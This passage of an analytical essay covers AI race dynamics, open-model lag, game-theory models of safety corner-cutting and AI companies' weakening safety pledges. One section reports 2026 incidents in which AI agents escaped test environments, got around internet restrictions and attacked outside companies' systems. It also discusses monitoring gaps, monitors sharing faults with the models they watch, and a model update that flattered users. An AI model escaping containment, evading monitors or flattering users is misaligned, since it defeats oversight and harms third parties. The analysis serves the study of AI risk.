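| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Overall | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
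| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide. A model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on the questions, deliberately or by accident. When Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind. Moonshot had announced that model's weights but not yet released them. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind and scored lower than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

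Release dates can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers test their models privately first. OpenAI was examining Astra in early August, when it was still unreleased. A lag of six to ten months is therefore more believable than three or four, at least for the difficult tasks that matter most for dangerous capability.

The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

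Cottier and Bye estimated that the Huawei site had capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Their 90% range was 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two of the Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei site. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

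One site doesn't show what a whole country can do, since a developer can spread its work over several sites. But figures for chip production support the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Followers with much less computing power can be only months behind because they can read published research, hire experienced staff and use distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Repeating a result also usually takes less computing power than getting it first. Having less computing power matters more once a model is finished, because a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power can run only about a fourteenth as many copies of the same model on the same kind of chip.

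### Why a delay isn't enough

A capability ranking compares developers with each other, but a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. If the leading company reaches that level in January, a careless developer seven months behind reaches it in August, even if the leader has moved far ahead by then. The careless developer's low ranking doesn't make its system less dangerous than the leader's was in January, although other people may have better defences by August.

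The delay helps only if something changes during those months. Researchers might find a safety method that followers adopt, companies might repair the software that a dangerous system would attack, or governments might stop the followers. If the dangerous period is equally likely to last any length up to two years, a developer four months behind has an 83% chance of arriving before it ends. The chance is 71% with a lag of seven months and 58% with a lag of ten. The disagreement over the length of the lag therefore changes q less than one might expect.

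A lag behind the leading developers can fail to protect people from hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in this area, yet Epoch AI's researchers found that it could use security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on the flaws being fixed. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Stronger models can help defenders find such flaws first, but defenders must also get the fixes to users.

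The computing gap also protects people less as time passes. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, hobbyists will have an ability about a year after it first needed a giant data centre. OpenAI similarly predicted in April 2026 that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American companies for long.

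The lag might instead grow if AI systems do more of the research, because companies with the most computing power could improve faster than their followers. The leader's systems might then be able to contain whatever a careless follower built. That would strongly support the concentration objection, but only if the leader kept control of its own systems during the fastest period of progress.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

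Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that reckless companies fall behind. "Corner-cutting is often competitive," they write. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down the flaws in the 737 MAX. Both companies were giants in competitive industries and remained giants after massive settlements. Yudkowsky and Soares think it isn't obvious that the companies' cultures made them less competitive in the long run.

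The Volkswagen case applies fairly well to AI. Drivers got cars that performed well, while other people breathed the extra pollution, so customers had little reason to punish the company until regulators caught it. A developer that doesn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons is in a similar position. Its customers get the model sooner, and nearly all the people who might die in an epidemic are not its customers.

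Boeing fits less well, because its own customers and their passengers suffered. The closest equivalent in AI is an agent that deletes a client's files or ignores instructions. Companies have a commercial reason to prevent such failures, and developers may learn something about alignment by doing so. They may not learn enough, because a system that behaves well in ordinary work could behave differently when it has a chance to escape control.

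Neither case shows that carelessness helps a company become capable. Volkswagen and Boeing had spent decades learning to build good cars and aircraft before these scandals, and Boeing's customers had few other places to buy large airliners. Both companies are also famous because they are large, while careless manufacturers that fail within a couple of years get little attention, so these two examples can't show how often cutting corners helps a company succeed.

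These cases do refute the strong claim that a company must be careful to be capable. A company can be excellent at the parts of its work that customers notice and careless about the rest. Car and aircraft makers also face official tests and accident investigations, and AI developers face much less of either. If a car maker could get away with cutting corners for seven years despite compulsory emissions tests, an AI developer could probably do so for the few months that separate the leaders from their followers.

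### The careful companies' own failures

The three companies with the best safety grades all disclosed serious problems in 2026, which Millar (2026) lists in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. In July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped from a secure test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Millar, the agents had coordinated their efforts to escape over several months. In September, Anthropic reported that people had repeatedly got past its safeguards and used its models for cyberattacks, mass surveillance and work on weapons. A week later, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

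Most of this came too late for the safety grades, since even the Google incidents became public only in September.

OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored some of this work under tighter controls and checked the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

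OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. Under the new rules, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Although an hour is a quick response for a human organisation, software that is attacking a network can do a lot in that time.

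The tighter controls did not prevent another breach. In September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models and using them with tools, but has since resumed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, and had learned that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

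These incidents are evidence of carelessness, but OpenAI also showed care by delaying its own research in response, at what it called great cost, and telling the public why. A less careful company might have had a similar breach and never noticed. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalize those that look hardest for problems. xAI and DeepSeek have published no such report, but that is no reason to think their models are under better control.

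The incidents also show that developers near the frontier face problems that weaker developers don't yet have. A model that is good at hacking may get out of a poorly secured test environment that would contain a weaker model. The difference in recorded failures may come partly from the models' ability and very little from the companies' habits.

### Careful enough?

Suppose five companies are certain to reach dangerous capability, their failures are independent, and society will accept a total risk of 1%. Each company must then keep its own risk to about 0.2%. A company with a risk of 2% would exceed that limit tenfold, even if its closest rival's risk were 20%. Safety grades can help show which of the two is more careful, but they don't measure whether either is within the limit.

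Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people grade Anthropic "on a curve", praising it for being better than its competitors even though a normal industry would not tolerate what it does. This criticism has force even for readers who don't share their view that every team would fail. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. So at two of the three most careful companies, much may depend on a few people's judgement under pressure.

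OpenAI doesn't claim to meet the safety standards of other dangerous industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day after the IANS report, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It says safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

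Greater capability also makes each lapse more serious. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models improve. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The attack on Hugging Face was carried out by a different model, without Astra's involvement.

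A company can therefore become both more careful and more dangerous. If it halves its yearly number of lapses but each one does four times as much damage, the expected damage doubles. OpenAI hopes to avoid this by using its models for protection. It expects them to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with the systems they protect. This could work well against thieves and ordinary software flaws, but it is less reassuring against misalignment if the monitoring model and the model it monitors were trained with the same methods and share the same faults.

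Developers behind the frontier will face the same problem later. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one that matches Astra's August 2026 ability should appear in the first half of 2027. Once the weights are released, its developer won't be able to pause it as OpenAI paused its own research jobs.

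## Why would a careful developer lower its standards when others are careless?

When OpenAI paused some of its research in August 2026, its rivals were free to continue. A careful developer might skip such a pause because its extra care may be useless if a careless rival causes a catastrophe anyway, and because the delay may let that rival win. Economists have modelled both incentives, and some researchers have tested how volunteers behave in similar situations.

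### Care above the minimum

In a pure weakest-link game, like the one on Hirshleifer's island, care above the lowest level costs money but adds no protection, so a player that takes 5 units of care when another takes 3 does better by cutting back to 3.

Varian analysed this game for two players. Each gets a benefit v if a shared system works and pays c for each unit of care. Even if the other player took plenty of care, each would stop when the next unit would cost more than it was worth. Suppose the system fails with probability exp(−x), where x is the lower of the two levels of care. A player with v = 20 and c = 1 would stop at 3.0 units, leaving a 5% chance of failure. A player with v = 5 and the same c would stop at 1.6 units, leaving a 20% chance. The first player then has no reason to go beyond 1.6, so the chance of failure is at least 20%. In general, the player with the lowest ratio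 of benefit to cost sets the limit.

The result can be worse than 20% because the game has many Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own. Any level of care from 0 to 1.6 is an equilibrium if both players choose it, so if each expects the other to take no care, each does best by taking none. Varian finds that this problem disappears when the players move in turn and the second can see what the first did. The first player can then choose 1.6, knowing that the second will match it.

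Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link games, because a player that slacks in one reduces its own safety too. Under the sum rule, a player can slack and rely on other people's work. He therefore expected people to come closest to the ideal under the weakest-link rule, followed by the sum rule and then the best-shot rule. This might explain why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on everyone doing their part.

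The careful player in Varian's game does no harm by cutting back, since its extra care protected nobody. The same is true of AI developers only if their failures are nested, meaning that the careless developer fails whenever a careful one would. In the earlier example, four developers each have a 1% risk and one has a 20% risk. If their failures are independent and one careful developer relaxes to 20%, the total risk rises from 23.2% to 37.9%.

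### Pairs cooperate, but groups of fifteen don't

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. When players chose at the same time, they still made some progress towards the ideal.

But van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, found that larger groups did very badly. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes how the experiment worked. In each round, 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University privately chose a level of effort from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus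 10 cents for every unit of their own. After each round, the experimenters normally announced only the lowest choice.

If everybody chose 7, each student earned $1.30, the most anyone could get. If everybody chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Nobody could gain by doing less than the others, and everybody wanted the same outcome. Even so, within ten rounds 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest effort.

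When the same two students stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Students who changed partners every round faced the same payments, but their efforts varied without a clear trend.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference between large groups and pairs. If a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is more than 50%. With one partner, the student must be more than 50% sure of that partner. With fourteen others who choose independently, the student must be about 95% sure of each. So people who would happily cooperate may hold back in a group of fifteen because they doubt one stranger.

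In another part of the experiment, van Huyck and colleagues made effort free. In the first round, 84% of the students chose the highest level, and by the fifth round 96% did. When effort cost money again, cooperating became risky, and within five rounds 84% of the students were at the lowest level, even though almost all had just cooperated in the same group.

In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt (2013) write that groups of three also tend to do fairly well, but that cooperation usually breaks down in groups of four or more. They tested whether one player could prevent this by choosing first, in public. In a significant number of four-player groups, the leader chose a high number and the others followed, but most groups still did poorly. Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers. It made no difference whether the leaders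 had volunteered or the experimenters had picked them at random.

Frontier developers are more like the fixed pairs than like fifteen students in that they are few, know each other and watch each other's behaviour for years. They can also talk to each other, which helped players in several other experiments. But the students gained nothing by undercutting each other, whereas an AI developer that takes less care than its rivals may get ahead of them.

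### A race for the highest score

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that advantage as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers build nothing, so only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

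A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

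- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

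se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then

1 − s = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. These conditions are extreme, since an e of 1 means bitter rivalry and a μ of 1 means that a team could make up the whole difference between the worst and the best capability by abandoning safety. The risk falls quickly if either condition is milder. Halving e or doubling μ lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

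The teams in this race all start out equally careful and cut their standards because they are close rivals, so a race to the bottom can begin without a reckless company. But a reckless company could make things worse. Suppose a developer has no enmity towards its rival (e = 0), but expects its own AI to be safe with a probability of 95% and the rival's with a probability of 50%. It would still give up some safety to win, because the world would be better off if it won than if the rival did.

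### Knowing the score

If each team learns either its own capability or every team's, the risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five, again with μ and e equal to 1.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team can set its safety as high as its lead and still be sure of not losing, even if its rivals drop all their precautions. If its capability is 0.9 and its closest rival's is 0.2, it can choose a safety of 0.7, and the risk is 30%. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader can choose a safety of only 0.1, and the risk is 90%. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is two-thirds. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety most when that capability is low, because it is then unlikely to win without cutting corners and so has little to lose by trying.

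This result depends on the tiniest lead being enough to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) allowed for luck in a race between two competitors, so that the one with the higher score would only probably win. With public information, competitors cut fewer corners when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. The second effect is stronger when small leads are very decisive, which makes public information more dangerous than private information. When luck matters more, public information is often safer.

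AI developers are probably nearer to the public case, because independent testers publish capability scores soon after each major release. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart, and the theory predicts the most corner-cutting when gaps are this small. But the scores don't measure everything that decides who wins, and a developer that is one point behind today may lead next month. If so, luck is important, and hiding the scores might do more harm than good.

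Emery and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety mattered, the more dangerous the race became. One reason is that the loser is usually the weaker competitor, which has cut more corners. Another is that each competitor relies on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own.

### Why everyone ends up at the most reckless level

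*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines a race with the weakest-link rule. Every player builds a system and decides how much freedom, x, to give it. More freedom makes the system stronger, but a catastrophe follows if anyone's x passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The threshold is the same for every player, so the total risk depends only on the highest x.

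If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize. Each player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α for all players, so a higher α makes a lead more decisive. If one of two players has an x 10% higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 57% when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30. The winner's payoff is π and the losers' is 0, while a catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1. A π of 0.1 therefore means that winning is worth a tenth as much as a catastrophe is bad. Players can have different values of π.

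In any equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of restraint. If one player is more restrained than the loosest player, it can loosen to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding risk, because the loosest player has already created that risk. It has this incentive however much it fears a catastrophe, as long as it places some value on winning.

Once all the players are equally careful, the only change that might tempt one of them is to lower its standards below everyone else's, which adds risk. The player with the highest π is the most willing to accept that risk for a better chance of winning. If that player doesn't want to lower its standards further, nobody does. If it does, the others follow. Whether a level of restraint can last therefore depends only on the most reckless player's preferences. A developer that underestimated the danger would presumably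 have much the same effect as one with a high π.

Polborn works out the risk for a simple case in which it rises in proportion to x. Suppose N players are level and the risk is R. If one player increases its x by 1%, its chance of winning goes up by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The risk goes up by 1% of R, and a catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus its expected share of the prize, π/N. The gain and the loss balance when

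(1 − R) × πα(N − 1)/N² = R × (1 + π/N)

With two players and a π of 0.1, R is 6.7% when α is 3 and 41.7% when α is 30. Neither player gains from the extra risk, because each still has an even chance of winning. When α is 30, each player's expected payoff is −0.39, compared with about 0.05 if both had kept the risk close to zero.

The formula also implies that only the most reckless player's π affects the risk. If one player has a π of 0.1 and the other 0.01, the risk at an α of 30 is still 41.7%. Making the cautious player more cautious doesn't change that, but lowering the reckless player's π to 0.01 reduces the risk to 6.9%.

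These figures are for the best equilibrium. As in Varian's game, there are worse ones. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium, because one player's restraint can't reduce a risk the others have already created. When a lead is decisive enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning.

Polborn's result is the clearest formal support for the idea that the least careful developer lowers everyone else's standards, but it relies on nested failures, meaning that a careful developer adds no new risk by loosening its standards to the reckless developer's level. If loosening did add risk, the careful developer would have a reason to stop before reaching that level. In the main model, loosening also adds no expense. Polborn notes that if a more powerful system costs more to build, players who care much less about winning may stay more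 restrained than the rest.

### Are more competitors worse?

The two models disagree about what happens when new competitors join:

| Number of developers | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Polborn, α = 3 | Polborn, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 4.5% | 32.0% |
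| 10 | 90% | 91% | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In the version with unknown capabilities, a team suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it would have won anyway. With ten teams, each has a one in ten chance of that. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same as the number of teams grows, so each team cuts more corners.

In Polborn's model, a player that goes further than the others can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, so it always faces the full danger it adds. Having more rivals reduces the benefit of going further, because a slightly stronger system is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. Two players are therefore the worst case. A single developer would be safest, since it would win without taking any risk.

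Neither result holds in every version. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an e of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to be the most capable of five.

In this comparison, Polborn assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players. If a third player with a π of 0.2 joins two players with a π of 0.1, the risk at an α of 30 rises from 41.7% to 55.6%. A larger group is more likely to include somebody very reckless, so it may be more dangerous in practice even if Polborn is right about equally reckless players.

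Polborn has since co-written a model that reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk goes up.

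Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a similar puzzle about countries. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is great, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.

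The newer model also predicts that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A careful developer in Polborn's earlier model has no such influence, because its restraint only makes it more likely to lose. A firm deciding whether to keep its standards would need to know which model is closer to its situation, and above all whether its rivals believe its promises.

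### An AI race with real players

The theory assumes that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually behave. The researchers recruited volunteers through a website, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

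At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. Both players therefore do well if they cooperate, but either could do even better by choosing Unsafe once while the other stays safe.

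Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who liked gambling in a separate test to choose Unsafe more often, but the test results didn't predict how often people chose it.

The clearest of the other patterns was that participants responded to what their rival had just done. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of that participant choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

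The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so being behind raised them. But this effect was only just significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the first-round choice. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The analysis was exploratory, so another experiment would need to confirm these patterns. They also don't establish cause, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

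The experiment is useful evidence that people match a rival's carelessness, but it differs from the situation that worries AI researchers because a reckless player could ruin only themselves. If a rival's failure could have ruined both players, some people might have been more careful out of concern for the other player, and some might have decided that their own caution was useless. Every participant also had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have been more careful without competition.

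Both researchers later joined a team that gave the same game to language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's two models chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and people did so 56% of the time. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

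These percentages don't measure how safe the models are. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce a sensible-looking series of moves without keeping track of the state of the race.

### Customers, courts and reputations

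In all these races, safety only slows a developer down. Real customers may pay extra for it, for example because they want an AI agent that won't leak their data. Suppose sales to such customers offset half the ground a team lost by being careful in the race of Armstrong and colleagues. With μ and e equal to 1 and capabilities unknown, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. If sales offset all of the lost ground, the teams would have no reason to skimp on safety.

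But as with Volkswagen's emissions, customers have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. Competition could therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice while weakening the rest.

A developer's reputation with other developers might matter as much as its reputation with customers. In the effort game, nearly all the students who kept the same partner reached the highest level, while those who changed partners did not. A developer that has kept difficult promises for years has a better chance of persuading rivals that it will keep the next one, as a commitment to go slower requires. Most of the models leave this out because the players choose only once. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers chose repeatedly, but only for a few rounds, and they had no reputation to protect afterwards.

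In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn, a developer that causes a disaster does not have to pay for the harm it does to others. Courts can make developers pay after smaller accidents, and that threat might make the most reckless developer more careful. In Polborn's model, this would help more than any amount of extra caution by its rivals. But Varian, who does include liability, shows that its effect depends on the form of the rule. After a catastrophe on the scale Polborn has in mind, there might also be no court to sue in and nobody left to pay damages.

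## Have AI companies' safety commitments risen or fallen under competition?

Most models of AI races predict that competitors will pull each other's standards down. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies and then compete to be safer, which it calls a "race to the top". Both outcomes have partly happened. Many more companies now publish safety frameworks, and some laws require them, but the leading companies promise less than they used to about when they would stop.

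### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic built its policy on if-then promises. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) within a few months of the policy's introduction. Governance researchers Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

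Some of this was plainly imitation. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that its separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Safeguards spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set called ASL-3, which includes filters that check requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says some other companies now use similar filters.

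Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, and governments were pushing in the same direction. Its own policy was partly a response to that pressure. In the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that the policy helped it satisfy its July 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House and those from the 2024 Seoul summit. It also credited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with the policy's general design.

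We can't know what would have happened without Anthropic's policy, but the pattern of adoption offers some clues. OpenAI borrowed particular tools from competitors, which suggests that it was doing more than meeting a government request. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still has no framework, so the governments' request alone was not enough. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba haven't published their own frameworks either. The race to the top therefore seems to have worked best among companies that were already fairly careful, and to have had much less effect on the least careful ones.

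Legislators have made part of the gain more durable. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act have started to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a compliance document too. Both companies also keep their older policies, which include voluntary promises that go beyond the law and that competition can still weaken.

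### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's promises had an exception from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop.

The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

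In April 2025, OpenAI announced a similar clause in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

To relax its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and tell the public. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. The requirement to remain more protective stops two companies with such clauses from undercutting each other endlessly, but it sets no fixed minimum. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still meet that requirement.

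The condition about overall risk is stricter, and whether OpenAI could meet it depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist whom OpenAI's model refuses might use the rival's model instead. If the rival's model would already help with nearly everything OpenAI's would, relaxing OpenAI's filters adds little risk. But a misaligned OpenAI system could escape regardless of what the rival had released. Weakening the safeguards against escape would add a new risk to the existing one, so an honest reading of the condition would rarely allow it. OpenAI decides for itself how to read the condition, and its leaders can act without waiting for the company's Safety Advisory Group.

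### Weaker pledges to pause

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some cited conditions about competitors, so competition played a part in at least some of the retreat. Reviewers for the institute's index accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They noted that industry leaders were retreating while publicly calling for a pause.

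Axios describes the reviewers as researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI, so they are not neutral. But Anthropic has published both its old promises and its new ones, so readers can see what it changed without relying on the reviewers' opinions.

AI companies showed signs of haste before their pledges changed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report on its flagship model, and the first version had little detail. That spring an OpenAI employee boasted that the company had never shipped an update to its main GPT-4o model so quickly. Days later OpenAI withdrew the update, which had made the model agree with almost anything users said.

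### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was adequate. Anthropic expected to need the strongest steps only rarely.

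The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has amended the text four times since February, and the July 2026 version compares with the policy of May 2025 like this:

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal or deletion, and a pause in training | No general duty to pause, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |
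| Protection against theft by states | Expected or required for the most dangerous models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| Reports to the public | Summaries when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

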